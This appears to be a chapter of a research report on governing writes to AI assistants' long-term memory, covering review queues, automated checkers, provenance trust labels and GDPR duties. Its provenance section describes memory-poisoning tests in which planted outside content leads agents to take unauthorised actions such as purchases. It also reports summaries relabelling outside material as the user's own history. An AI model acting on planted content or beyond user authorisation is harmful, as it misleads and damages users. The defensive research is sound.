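Monteiro and colleagues' results give some support for a p of 0.2. Their participants rated 16% of the inferences as inaccurate and another 7% as accurate but uncomfortable, so about 23% were wrong or unwelcome. Participants chose half the inferences themselves and the tool picked the most sensitive of the rest, so the sample was not random. Using the 23% figure counts true but unwelcome entries as errors, which seems reasonable because the user would want to stop those too.

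The harm from an error is much harder to estimate, and the decision often depends on it. With the other values unchanged, an inference is worth holding only if an error would take more than about 4.4 minutes of the user's time. If "User likes Nirvana" were wrong, she would get a few unwanted song recommendations. The rule therefore supports reviewing only inferences that could do real damage.

Whether to hold a write for review also depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches. If a wrong inference would waste 20 minutes, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors saves an expected 3.2 minutes and takes 0.7 minutes, so the review is worthwhile. But in one experiment, people caught only 13.6% of an agent's bad requests. At that rate, review would save an expected 0.54 minutes and still take 0.7, which is worse than not reviewing.

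The rule treats each write separately, but adding one to the queue can affect how well the user reviews the others. Holding all 24 of the week's stated facts would waste about 14 minutes of the user's time. If the extra reading also lowered her catch rate on the 12 inferences from 80% to 60%, and each could do 50 minutes of harm, she would lose another 24 minutes. It is therefore better to leave borderline items out of the queue.

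Some systems decide which entries to admit without taking any of the user's time. The one in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) scores each candidate entry on five signals, including usefulness and reliability, and admits it if the weighted total reaches a threshold. However, a high score for usefulness can make up for a low score for reliability, so the system could admit a false entry about an allergy because it would seem very useful.

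### When review after saving does as well

The rule compares holding a write with never reviewing it. A third option is for the user to review the entry after the assistant saves it. This takes her the same half-minute, may catch the same errors, and makes correct entries available from the start, but an incorrect entry could cause harm before she reviews it.

In the insomnia example, review prevents 8 minutes of expected harm, while lateness and refusals cause at most 0.2 minutes. Holding the entry is therefore better than saving it first if more than 2.5% of the harm would occur before a later review. If the user checks her memory every Sunday and won't ask for a training plan for weeks, saving first works at least as well. If she might ask for the plan tonight, the operator should hold the entry.

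This assumes the harm can be undone. The user can ask for a new training plan, but she can't unsend an email in which the assistant told her manager that she sleeps badly. The assistant may also have used the entry to write others, such as "User should avoid evening exercise", and she would have to find and delete those too.

### Four treatments

Nobody can estimate six numbers for every entry, so an operator would normally decide, for each kind of write, whether the assistant should save the entry, save it provisionally, hold it for approval, or never save it.

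| Proposed write | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | "User prefers short emails" | Save |
| Inferred preference | "User likes Nirvana" | Save provisionally |
| Inferred health or belief | "User has insomnia" | Never save, or hold if the user has opted in |
| Imported content | "User is flying to Lisbon on Friday" | Hold |
| Overwriting a confirmed record because the user stated a change | Leeds becomes Bristol after "I've moved" | Save, and keep the old version |
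| Overwriting a confirmed record because of an inference | Leeds becomes Bristol after she asks about rents there | Hold |
| Deletion at the user's request | "Forget my old job" | Save |
| Deletion on the assistant's initiative | Removing a nut allergy | Hold |

Preferences are treated more leniently than health and beliefs because a wrong guess about music, for example, does little harm. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) makes a similar distinction when the assistant is about to use a memory. If an entry's status is uncertain, the paper's policy keeps constraints and current preferences but excludes beliefs and unverified facts.

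The row for inferred health and beliefs is the most debatable. The rule favours holding the insomnia entry for review, but it assumes that the user is willing to be asked. A user who has never agreed to health memories may find the question as unwelcome as the entry, so the safer default is not to propose the entry. The assistant can still save a health condition that the user asks it to remember.

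Operators can also forbid inferences that tend to be wrong in a predictable way. The memory extraction instructions in *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, forbid using someone's profession to infer that they are "currently employed", or using a former work location to infer where they live now.

Content imported from a tool or a third party needs approval because it may be about someone else, or a stranger may have planted it. One set of instructions in *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) forbids the model to record such content as a plain fact about the user unless the user has endorsed it. Holding such an entry for review usually does little harm, because the assistant can still look up the source, such as an airline's email, in the meantime.

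The user's wording affects whether an agent should overwrite a memory. Mullick and Tüzün's system keeps "lives in Istanbul" if the user is "thinking about moving to London", and replaces it once she has "moved to London". A change the user has stated should take effect immediately. Saving the old version makes the change easy to reverse if the agent misunderstood.

### Provisional writes in a working system

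The *Agent Memory Guide* for MemberJunction, a software platform for building AI agents, describes provisional writes in unusual detail. An agent can record a note such as "User prefers bar charts over pie charts" during a task. The note is immediately available to later tasks, is labeled "(provisional)", and expires after seven days unless the system promotes it.

When a provisional note conflicts with an established one, the agent is instructed to follow the provisional one. MemberJunction's design document, *Agent In-Flight Memory Writes* (2026), explains that a user who has just said she now loves blue charts shouldn't keep getting red ones because of a preference she expressed months ago. The document explicitly accepts that an unchecked note will briefly outrank checked ones.

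To limit damage, the platform lets agents save preferences and background facts as provisional notes, but not standing instructions. A provisional note can't apply to everyone who uses the platform, and by default an agent can save at most five per run.

During testing of an early version, a user corrected the agent with "never use pie charts, bar charts only". The software found an old note with the opposite instruction, treated the correction as a duplicate of it, and strengthened the old note. The developers then changed the software to merge a new note into an existing one only if the wording is essentially identical.

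The provisional stage is much shorter than seven days, because a background process runs about every 15 minutes, checks each provisional note for duplicates, and promotes the rest. The design document also called for discarding notes that a model judges to be wrong, but the guide describes only the duplicate check and leaves contradictions to later maintenance. A false note that duplicates nothing can therefore become established within about 15 minutes without the user confirming it.

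That may be tolerable for preferences the user has just stated, the case MemberJunction was addressing, but promoting an inference should require new evidence. The agent described in *Memory Layers* holds back sensitive or interpretive entries until the session ends or they are repeated. *REAL* (2026) restricts use more strictly, keeping low-confidence facts out of its core evidence until later conversation confirms them.

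The new evidence has to come from the user. If the assistant lightens her training because of the insomnia entry and then treats their conversation about the lighter plan as confirmation, it is counting a result of the entry as evidence for it.

Letting the newest note override older ones is also risky when the new note is an inference. MemberJunction restricts what a note can be about, but doesn't require that the user said it. An agent could turn one request for a pie chart into a provisional preference that overrides the user's explicit choice of bar charts. A provisional inference should never override a record the user has confirmed; only a newer statement from the user should.

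A single seven-day limit for everything is also crude. In Mullick and Tüzün's system, facts about travel and other logistics lose half their weight in four days, while facts about identity take 19.

### Setting rules in advance

Users can also make some of these decisions once per subject instead of for each entry. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 people about times they had wanted an AI to forget something, and sorted the 179 incidents into 15 categories, including health and finances as well as negative self-image and career-sensitive information. One example is a user who doesn't mind the assistant knowing that she works in technology, but doesn't want it to remember that she is looking for another job.

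The Fence system asks the user to choose which categories to protect, with all 15 selected at the start. A language model then checks each message. If it detects a protected subject, Fence keeps the whole conversation out of memory and, by default, deletes it after 24 hours. The user can override this for any conversation.

Xu and colleagues compared Fence with ordinary clean-up, in which the assistant saves information and the user removes it afterwards. The Fence version also had all the clean-up controls. The 15 participants lived in the United States, used AI at least weekly and had previously wanted an assistant not to keep something. Each tried both versions, in varying order, in a session of about an hour, with a fictional scenario based on their own experience.

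| Median rating | Clean-up | Fence | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of what the system remembers | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.028 |
| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 | 0.038 |
| Trust | 3 | 4 | 0.036 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 4 | 3 | 0.288 |

Participants understood and trusted Fence more, but the reduction in effort could have been due to chance. Their behavior in the clean-up version may be more informative than their ratings. The researchers had told them to assume they didn't want the information kept, but only three of the 15 found the page for managing memories. Seven asked the assistant to forget instead. The assistant told one of them that it no longer remembered a phone number, but the participant could still see the number in the chat and said "I don't believe it." Review after saving depends on users finding the controls and trusting them.

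Xu and colleagues also suggest that protection didn't reduce usefulness, since participants were less frustrated with Fence and felt that it met their needs better. An hour is too short to show this, because the main drawback of not remembering something comes weeks later, when the user has to explain it again. The study also didn't test approval of individual entries, so it can't show whether advance rules work better than a review queue.

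On a benchmark of 1,300 messages, Fence's classifier detected 82% of the protected subjects, and about a third of its detections were wrong according to the researchers' labels. Each false alarm can exclude an entire conversation, which one participant disliked because a long chat might hold months of unrelated material. A correct detection can also be unwelcome, if a user writing a novel wants the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past.

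Advance rules suit subjects the user never wants recorded. They don't help with accuracy, since they wouldn't stop a false entry about a permitted subject, such as her taste in films.

### What the law requires

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and requires organisations to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected "without undue delay". These accuracy provisions don't require the user's approval before an assistant saves an inference.

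These duties cover conclusions about a person as well as the information behind them. An inference about someone's health can count as health data, which has stricter rules, even if it came from an ordinary source such as a shopping list.

In October 2026, EU governments agreed on their position on proposed changes to the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), but negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come.

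Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects records to identify opinions clearly and, where appropriate, to show whose they are. It says that a record that does this may be difficult to call inaccurate. "User has insomnia", stored as a fact, is therefore harder to defend than "The assistant's guess, from two late nights: user may be sleeping badly". But if the assistant lightens the user's training plan in either case, the label protects the company more than the user.

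Someone who disputes a record can ask the organisation to restrict its use while the organisation checks the record's accuracy. For an assistant, that could mean moving the disputed entry back into the review queue. The ICO's *Your right to get your data corrected* is under review because of a law passed in June 2025, so its guidance may change.

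## Checking a proposed memory against its evidence and its source

The software can save stated facts and hold inferences only if it can tell them apart. The assistant may mislabel its own entry, since the misreading that turned two late nights into insomnia could also lead it to record the insomnia as something the user said. A separate checker, such as a short program or another call to a language model, can examine the entry before the software saves it.

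The checker has to determine whether the conversation supports everything the entry says and who supplied the evidence. The conversation doesn't fully support "User has insomnia," even though all the evidence came from the user. "User is flying to Lisbon on Friday" may match an email word for word, but the user didn't write the email. Even an entry that passes both checks can be false.

### Whether the evidence supports the whole entry

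*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) is the fullest study of whether evidence supports a memory. Its audit method, DerivAudit, breaks each entry into the parts that must all hold. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of the move, of the new job, and that the job was the reason for the move. A conversation might mention the move in March and the job in May without connecting them. Perhaps the user moved to be near a sister and found work afterwards.

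Liu and Zhao audited 400 unedited entries that language models had written from two public collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium. Each entry cited passages as evidence. The researchers judged every entry twice, first on the cited passages alone and then with up to 12 more that a keyword search found in the earlier conversation. They excluded anything said after the entry was written and did not count older memories as evidence, whereas the word-overlap measure in Dash and colleagues' study of ChatGPT did.

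| | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Entries whose citations were insufficient | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of those that the wider history supported | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| All entries supported, citations only | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| All entries supported, wider history | 79.5% | 77.0% |

Most entries that looked unsupported were therefore valid but badly cited. A checker that reads only the citations would reject them, and the user would have to explain the same things again.

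The wider conversation history can also reveal an error that an entry's cited passages don't. In one conversation Tim says he is learning the violin, and elsewhere he says he has been playing the piano for about four months. According to the entry, he has been learning the violin for about four months. The entry passed when it was checked against only the passages it cited, and failed once the other passages were included.

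After the wider search, 391 entries had a settled label, and 78 of them (20%) were unsupported or contradicted. Many of the mistakes were small. Sharon Brown, one of HaluMem's invented users, hoped to set up a sports academy, but the entry described her as "actively building" it. Another speaker was learning about modifying car bodies, but the entry recorded the modifications as done. Someone skimming entries to approve could easily miss either mistake.

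The labels came mainly from language models. Two runs judged each part of an entry separately, and a third settled disagreements without being shown which run gave which answer. Human reviewers agreed with the labels on 96% of a sample. The models also gave separate answers on whether the evidence supported a part and whether it contradicted it. When the researchers reworded the instructions, these separate answers scored 0.81 to 0.91 for stability, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for a single combined label. Instructions for a checker could also ask for the two answers separately.

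### How much the model checkers let through

Liu and Zhao next had three open models decide which of the 391 entries to admit. Each cell below gives the share of unsupported entries admitted, followed by the share of valid entries admitted.

| Checker | Citations only | Wider history | Wider history, with each required part listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 84.6% / 90.4% | 80.8% / 90.1% | 76.9% / 90.7% |
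| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% / 83.7% | 76.9% / 97.1% | 59.0% / 93.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% / 94.6% | 89.7% / 97.4% | 88.5% / 97.4% |

Even with the fullest check, the models admitted 59% to 89% of the unsupported entries. Without a checker, 20% of the saved entries would have been unsupported. The fullest check would have lowered that share to about 14% with Gemma, 17% with Qwen and 18% with Llama.

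The wider history made Gemma and Llama better at keeping valid entries, but it also made them admit more bad ones. An operator who measured only how many valid entries were kept would have considered the change a clear success.

These are mid-sized open models, well behind the best available in late 2026, and a stronger model might do better. But adding a checker doesn't guarantee that it will reject unsupported entries. Qwen admitted 96% to 99% of them before the researchers tuned its threshold.

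The decision rule from the previous section gives a rough estimate of such a checker's benefit. In the insomnia example, Gemma's fullest check would prevent an average of 4.1 minutes of harm and lose about 0.2 minutes by rejecting valid entries. The user's own review would prevent 8.0 minutes and lose 0.7. Gemma's check is worth running because it takes none of the user's time, but it provides only about half the benefit of her own review. This estimate assumes that Gemma catches false entries as often as unsupported ones, which nobody has measured.

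Sending rejected entries to the user would be better than discarding them. If the 40 weekly writes resembled Liu and Zhao's sample, Gemma would flag about five, of which about three would be unsupported. About five other unsupported entries would get through. Passing such a check isn't a good enough reason to save something like an inference about health.

### Why true pieces make a false whole harder to reject

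To find out why the checkers did so badly, Liu and Zhao built 70 sets of matched examples. Each set kept the entries the same but varied whether the relevant passages were together or scattered through the conversation. With scattered passages, Qwen caught only 8.6% of the invalid entries when asked about the entry as a whole, and 11.4% when given a list of its parts.

Related facts, more than the distance between passages, led the checker to accept false entries. Once the move and the job are both on record, "because of the new job" looks like something the user probably said. When the researchers replaced the plausible passages with irrelevant ones of similar length, in the same positions, acceptance of the same false entries fell from between 65% and 88%, depending on the checking method, to between 0% and 10%. The checker could detect missing evidence. In another test, the researchers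 removed all the evidence for the relation an entry asserted, and the checker switched to rejecting the entry in 88% to 100% of cases.

The insomnia entry would benefit in the same way. Suppose the user has also mentioned drinking coffee in the evening and feeling tired at work. Both remarks are true, and together they make insomnia look better supported, but she may just have a deadline.

Checking an entry's facts one at a time can miss unsupported relations between them. On a separate set of 512 constructed entries, this method caught 16.5% of the unsupported relations with Qwen and none with Gemma, because the list of facts to check left out the links between them. Asking about the whole entry caught 60.8% with Qwen and 93.7% with Gemma. But Gemma's 93.7% is a poor predictor of results in ordinary use, since the same kind of question caught at most a third of the unsupported entries in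 the natural sample.

A longer checklist can cause the opposite mistake, rejecting valid entries. Liu and Zhao took valid entries and added true facts for the models to check. Gemma accepted 93.3% of the entries with no additions, 12.1% with two and 2.6% with four. Llama's acceptance rate fell from 97.4% to 35.5% with four. Qwen's barely changed, although its confidence dropped for almost every entry.

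Liu and Zhao attribute this to noise that builds up as a model makes more checks. Part of it may have a simpler explanation. The additional facts came from other entries about the same conversation, but the evidence shown to the checker stayed the same. That evidence may have contained nothing to support some of the additions, in which case doubting them was reasonable. Either way, a checklist should cover only what the entry says, and the checker needs to see evidence for every item on it.

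The best response to a doubtful entry is often to save less of it. If the "because" in "User moved to Boston because of a new job" is doubtful, the agent can save "User moved to Boston" and "User has a new job" as separate entries. This works when the shorter version follows from the original. "Plans to build an academy" does not follow from "is building an academy", so that correction is a new claim and needs its own check.

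### What wrong and missing memories did to later answers

A checker can fail by admitting a bad entry or by rejecting a good one, and Liu and Zhao measured how each error affects later answers. They gave each of three models the same question and surrounding text, and changed only whether one memory was correct, distorted or absent. A distorted memory raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points across the models. Removing a correct memory raised the rate by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that needed that memory.

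The effects are this large mainly because the researchers chose one question whose right answer was changed by the distortion and another that could be answered only from the missing memory. The results show that models rely heavily on what is in memory, but not how often an ordinary conversation depends on a single entry.

The two errors may also affect the user differently. An assistant with no record of her allergies can ask about them before suggesting a recipe, but one with the wrong allergy on file has no reason to ask.

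### Other checks before saving

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a system that asks a language model five times to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the source supports an entry. The system saves the entry if the average rating is at least 0.7.

Zhang and Li tested the gate by changing one detail in half of the candidate entries, for example replacing Sweden with Germany as the country someone had moved from. On short artificial texts, the share of saved entries that were wrong fell from 50% to 1.2%. On two sets of longer conversations, it fell only to 34.1% and 36.7%. These shares imply that the gate caught about 70% of the altered entries in the first set and 46% in the second.

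The gate also rejected 42% of the correct entries in the first set, compared with 7% in the second. The facts in the second set were explicit, such as someone's occupation, while those in the first were often implied or spread over many turns. The gate is therefore safest for explicitly stated facts, where checking is least needed.

Its catch rates are higher than those in DerivAudit, but the test was easier because a changed country is simpler to spot than an invented reason. The researchers had also put the correct version of each fact into memory beforehand, so the gate could detect a contradiction. When a user mentions something for the first time, there is no correct entry to compare it with. On the artificial texts, asking the model ten times instead of once improved precision by at most two points, because a model that misreads a passage tends to repeat the error.

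A checker can also work without a language model. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) accepts an entry only if the cited passage appears in the source and contains every content word of the new value in the same order. In the paper's test, this rule accepted all 60 valid entries and rejected all 179 false ones. A Qwen model given the same entries accepted 72 of the false ones.

The perfect score is little evidence that the rule catches other kinds of mistakes. The researchers made the false entries by inserting a negation, substituting a word from outside the source or changing the word order, which are the changes the rule is designed to detect. It doesn't detect a missing word. If the user says "I'm not allergic to sesame", the value "allergic to sesame" passes, because its words all appear in the right order. The same value would pass if the user said "My sister is allergic to sesame",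 even if the entry were about the user. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't establish whether an entry is true or who did what.

A word check would also reject almost every inference. If a user mentions marking essays on *Macbeth*, for example, it would reject the entry "teaches English" because the user never said those words. The check is therefore useful mainly for confirming that an entry repeats something in the source.

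No gate can correct a write that the assistant fails to propose, and missed updates are common. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested six memory systems on long conversations with 20 invented users. In the shorter version of the test, the systems missed 37% to 94% of the updates they should have made. MemOS missed the fewest, but several of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company that makes MemOS.

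Five of the six systems could be scored, and at most 62% of the memories each one extracted were accurate. Accuracy was 86% to 92% for memories that matched something in the benchmark that a system was supposed to remember. The errors were therefore concentrated in the other memories, many of which may not have been worth saving. Proposing fewer memories might improve a system's memory more than adding another checker.

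### Checking again after the first save

An entry that passed when it was new can become wrong when the software rewrites it. ChatGPT's newer memory, for example, keeps revising a summary in the background. Liu and Zhao tracked entries through repeated rewriting and looked for changes in the recorded time of an event or in whether it was recorded as planned, uncertain or done. With Gemma as the writer, 8.4% of entries had the timing wrong at first and 69.7% did by the fourth round. Errors about whether something had happened rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. The mix of entries also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain all of the increase.

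Each rewrite of a memory needs a check against the original conversation, because checking it only against the previous version would let small changes add up. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a consistency check before every memory consolidation, but the framework is conceptual and the paper reports no test of it.

The alternative is to save freely and check an entry when the assistant is about to use it. GitHub does this in Copilot, its coding assistant. Copilot records facts about a project, such as a rule that the version number must match in three files, and stores the exact lines of code that support each fact. Before using a fact, Copilot reads those lines in the current version of the project. If they contradict the fact, its instructions encourage it to save a correction (GitHub, 2026).

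Checking a memory when it is about to be used avoids checking entries that nobody will ever need, and it accounts for changes since the save. The check takes only a few quick reads, which added no significant delay in GitHub's tests. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), individual subscribers have had Copilot Memory switched on since March unless they opt out.

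To test the checks, GitHub's engineers planted memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. They report that agents caught the contradictions in every case, but they don't say how many cases there were. These errors were also easy to catch. A false conclusion drawn from three correctly cited lines would be a harder test, given what Liu and Zhao found.

In a trial with real developers, projects accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. This is good evidence that memory helps, but it doesn't show how much the checking contributed, because the trial didn't test memory without the checks.

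The method suits code because the fact is about the code itself, so reading the current files settles whether the version numbers must still match. A conversation shows only what the user said at the time. If she wrote in April that she lived in Leeds, rereading the message in November will confirm that she said so, but she may have moved since. Checking the conversation when the memory is used can catch a misquotation or a bad inference, but not a change she hasn't mentioned.

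Copilot requires citations for facts about a project to pass verification. It also stores citations for personal preferences, sometimes with the user's own words, but GitHub documents only that Copilot uses its "best judgment" to confirm that a preference still applies.

Copilot also deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, and successful use may restart that period. An assistant with personal memory shouldn't keep an inference longer because it was used, since using an inference doesn't confirm it.

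### Who supplied the evidence

Copilot also creates facts about a project only in response to actions by people who have permission to change it. A personal assistant reads material from many more people, some of whom may want to mislead it.

The assistant is itself an unreliable source. Chen and colleagues included conversations in which the assistant mentions something false about the user, who neither confirms nor corrects it. MemOS saved 55% of these false statements and Mem0, another memory system, saved 43%. Memobase saved only 19%, but it also missed 85% of what it should have remembered. A checker that accepts the whole transcript as evidence will find these entries well supported, because the assistant did say them. A checker should therefore count the assistant's remarks as evidence only if the user has agreed with them.

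*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ranks sources by trust on six levels. The examples below apply these levels to a personal assistant, starting with the lowest.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Unknown | An old entry with no record of its source |
| External | An airline's email or a web page |
| Trusted tool | A time zone reported by the user's own calendar |
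| User history | "I don't own a car", from an earlier chat |
| User-confirmed | An entry the user approved on a confirmation screen |
| System | A rule set by the company that runs the assistant |

A trusted tool can deliver untrustworthy content. For example, the user's genuine mail program may deliver a message written by a stranger. Under Xu and colleagues' rules, that message keeps the lower trust level of its author's channel.

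### The lowest source sets the level

When an entry draws on several sources, each claim in it can have no higher trust level than the least trusted source that supports it. Suppose the assistant writes "User is flying to Lisbon on Friday and prefers a window seat". The flight comes from an email, so it counts as external, while the preference comes from the user and keeps the level of user history. A single label for the whole sentence would have to be the lower one, so it is better to save the two claims separately.

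Only a recorded confirmation can raise the level, and it applies only to what the user confirmed. If the user confirms the Lisbon flight, that doesn't confirm a hotel booking mentioned in the same email.

Under this rule, a claim can become less trusted when a second source agrees with it. If the user says she is flying on Friday and the airline's email agrees, the email becomes one of the claim's sources, and the claim's level drops to external. An operator could avoid this by storing the user's statement and the email's version as separate entries.

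The agent must not be able to edit the label, because it condenses text and the source is one of the first details lost in a summary. "A web page recommended this" can become "the user usually does this" without anyone intending it. In one group of Xu and colleagues' tests, 96% to 100% of the summaries presented outside material as the user's own history, an established routine or something with similar authority.

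The platform, meaning the software around the model, sets the source label according to the channel through which the text arrived. It labels a message from the mail connection as mail, whatever the model later writes about it. The words "the user has confirmed this" inside an entry have no effect, because a confirmation counts only if the interface recorded the user giving it.

Summaries can also overstate what a trusted source said. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which stored notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had. A source label wouldn't reveal this, because the claim did come from the user.

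### How the trust labels performed

Xu and colleagues use the labels when an agent is about to act. An agent may use external material for reading, but it needs a user-confirmed entry before it makes a purchase, changes a password or does anything else with outside effects. They tested whether outside content stored in memory could lead an agent to take such an action without permission.

In 30 constructed cases with memories written by a Qwen model, the agent took the unauthorised action 93% of the time without the labels and the rule. With them, it never took the unauthorised action, and all 12 actions that the user had confirmed went ahead. In a larger test using 3,680 web pages, two filters that looked for suspicious wording let through 61% and 69% of the unauthorised actions, while the labels let through none.

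The zeros are not very surprising, because the rule requires a confirmation and the outside content in these tests never had one. The tests show that the software applied the rule correctly and still let legitimate actions through. Some of those actions failed to go ahead when the agent did not retrieve the right entry. With 20 distracting entries in memory, 79% of the confirmed actions went ahead when the agent retrieved ten entries, and 99% did when it retrieved 20.

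The weaker versions show why the label has to be separate from the text. Describing the source inside the entry, with no rule to enforce it, left the rate of unauthorised actions at 97% or higher in two of the tests. When a model was asked to work out the source from the wording, a strict version blocked every legitimate action and a permissive one let through 98% of the unauthorised ones.

The check depends on the platform labelling entries correctly. When Xu and colleagues deleted 20% of the labels, the software treated those entries as unknown. It blocked every unauthorised action but let through only 81% of the legitimate ones. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of the unauthorised actions succeeded. False labels can therefore do real damage, whereas missing ones mostly inconvenience the user. A genuine confirmation can also do damage if the user didn't read what she was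 approving.

Because the rule limits what an entry can do, the assistant wouldn't have to hold all imported content for review. It could save the Lisbon flight with an external label and mention that there is an email about it, but it couldn't cancel the user's Friday dinner until she confirmed the trip. This would spare her some reviews, provided that no later part of the system ignores the label.

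Lin and colleagues cite work in which stronger penalties for untrusted sources could restore accuracy but also shut out legitimate evidence. They recommend that anyone evaluating such a system report separately how many legitimate writes it accepts.

### Where inferences fit

The six levels describe who supplied the evidence, and none covers inferences. "User was up late twice this week" and "User has insomnia" both come from the user's own messages, so both would count as user history. An entry needs a second label for how the assistant derived it.

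*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a system that stores each item with its origin, its creation time and a pointer to its evidence. Inferred items have their own origin label, separate from those for dialogue, documents and manual entries. The system also keeps curated facts apart from its inferences, so that a bad guess can't overwrite them.

In this design, the software ensures that an answer cites only items the model has opened. A model still judges whether those items support the answer, and Liu and Zhao's results show how often such judgments are wrong. Zhu and Wu therefore go too far when they say that the design structurally excludes fabrication.

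The platform can't set the second label from the channel, because a stated fact and an inference may arrive in the same message. A cautious default would treat every entry as an inference unless a check like Cui and colleagues' finds its words in something the user wrote. "User teaches English" would then correctly count as an inference. Some plain paraphrases would too, so the user would have to review a few entries she had in effect already stated. The check would also have to compare the subject of the sentence and any negation, or "I'm not allergic to sesame" could still be recorded as an allergy the user stated.

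## Running the review queue

Some entries need human review, however good the checker is. Suppose the operator saves the week's 24 stated facts and at first holds everything else. The 12 inferences and 4 pieces of imported content form a queue of 16 writes. The operator must decide who reviews them, when, what the reviewer sees, and what happens to entries that nobody reviews.

### Who reads the entries

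Automation Anywhere, which sells software for automating office work, has administrators review the memories its agent proposes. According to the company's *Agent Memory Overview*, the agent looks through users' messages in the background for anything worth remembering, gives each candidate a confidence score between 0 and 1, and stores it as pending. An administrator sees the proposed memory, the message it came from and the score, then approves or rejects it. Administrators can view the memories of everyone who uses their agent, while users can view only their own.

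The user is a better reviewer than an administrator for entries about her personal life. If an entry says she might have insomnia, an administrator wouldn't know whether it's true, and she probably doesn't want the person who runs the office software to read it. An administrator can, however, tell whether someone is the company's chief technology officer, and may be quicker than the user to recognise text that an outsider planted.

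The confidence score may be unreliable because it comes from the same agent that may have misread the conversation. Automation Anywhere advises administrators to reject low-confidence candidates when the queue is too long. This shortens the queue but leaves in the mistakes the agent was confident about.

GitHub (2026) relies on agents' confidence even more in Issues, its tool for tracking bugs and tasks. Changes that an agent rates as high-confidence take effect at once, while the rest wait for approval with the agent's reason attached. This is reasonable for labels on bug reports, which anyone on the project can correct. GitHub warns that approvals are "a workflow convenience, not a security control", since an agent with permission to change an issue can make the change without suggesting it first. A memory system that holds writes for review therefore has to block them in the software that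 saves entries, rather than rely on an instruction asking the agent to wait.

A model can also review entries, but in Liu and Zhao's tests, the models approved most of the unsupported ones. A model's approval therefore shouldn't replace the user's where an error could do real harm.

### During the conversation or afterwards

Hermes Agent, from the AI developer Nous Research, lets the user choose whether to review its memory writes. It keeps its memory in two short text files, one for its own notes and one for a user profile, which typically holds five to ten entries. The agent can write to these files during a conversation. After the agent replies, a background process goes over the conversation and may save more.

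Approval is off by default, according to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*. After a background save, the user sees a line such as "Memory updated", but not the new entry unless she asks for more detailed notices. Even with approval off, Hermes holds the write when the background process tries to change or remove an existing entry, but it saves additions without holding them. This is sensible if the user wants only a little review, since wrong deletions are the hardest errors to notice.

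With approval on, every write needs her consent. If she is working in the command line, Hermes shows her each proposed entry during the conversation, and she approves or rejects it immediately. Writes from messaging apps, scripts and the background process go to a pending list, which she opens with a command.

Asking the user to approve an entry on the spot gets an answer while they still remember the context, and the entry can't be forgotten in a list. But it interrupts them, and someone trying to finish an email has good reason to press yes just to carry on. A pending list avoids the interruption and lets the user compare several entries at once, but it only works if they remember to open it. Nous Research's troubleshooting advice suggests that people don't always remember. It lists a write still awaiting approval as one possible reason an agent has forgotten something it was told to remember,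 and it suggests listing the pending writes and then approving them all.

The "approve all" command saves the user some typing after she has read the list, but she can also use it without reading. It takes no more effort for 78 entries than for three, so it becomes more tempting as the list grows. An operator could keep bulk approval for preferences and require a separate answer for each entry about health and each change to a confirmed record. Bulk rejection can stay, since the user can always tell the assistant something again.

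Augment Code, which makes a coding assistant, asks for review between those two moments. According to its *How we built Memory Review* (2025), the agent's summary at the end of a turn includes a note such as "1 Pending Memory", which the user can open in the chat to approve, edit or discard the entry. The task is done by then, but the user hasn't yet forgotten the conversation. This seems the best of the available times to ask about an inference, although the company gives no figures on how often people open the note.

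The edit button is useful too. With Hermes's pending list, the user can only approve or reject "User has insomnia". Editing would let her narrow it to "User was up late twice this week", which is true and might be useful for a few days.

### What the reviewer needs to see

A review item should show the proposed wording, the user's own words behind it, what kind of write it is, and any record it would replace. If she lives in Leeds and has asked about rents in Bristol, the item might look like this:

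| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposed entry | "User lives in Bristol" |
| Your words | "What does a two-bedroom flat in Bristol rent for?" (3 November) |
| Kind | The assistant's inference |
| Would replace | "User lives in Leeds", which you confirmed in April |

"User lives in Bristol" looks like a routine update if the reviewer sees nothing else. If the reviewer can also see the user's question about rents, the entry is plainly a guess, since she may have been asking for her brother. When an entry comes from imported content, the queue should show the email or web page instead of the user's words and label it as imported.

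Seeing the old record matters most when the assistant rewrites part of an entry. Hermes used to have a command that replaced a whole entry. Nous Research removed it because models used it to change a single detail and erased the entry's other facts. Hermes now shows the full entry that a pending change or removal would affect. Seeq's *AI Assistant Memories*, the help page for an industrial data tool, describes a similar comparison of the original and updated text.

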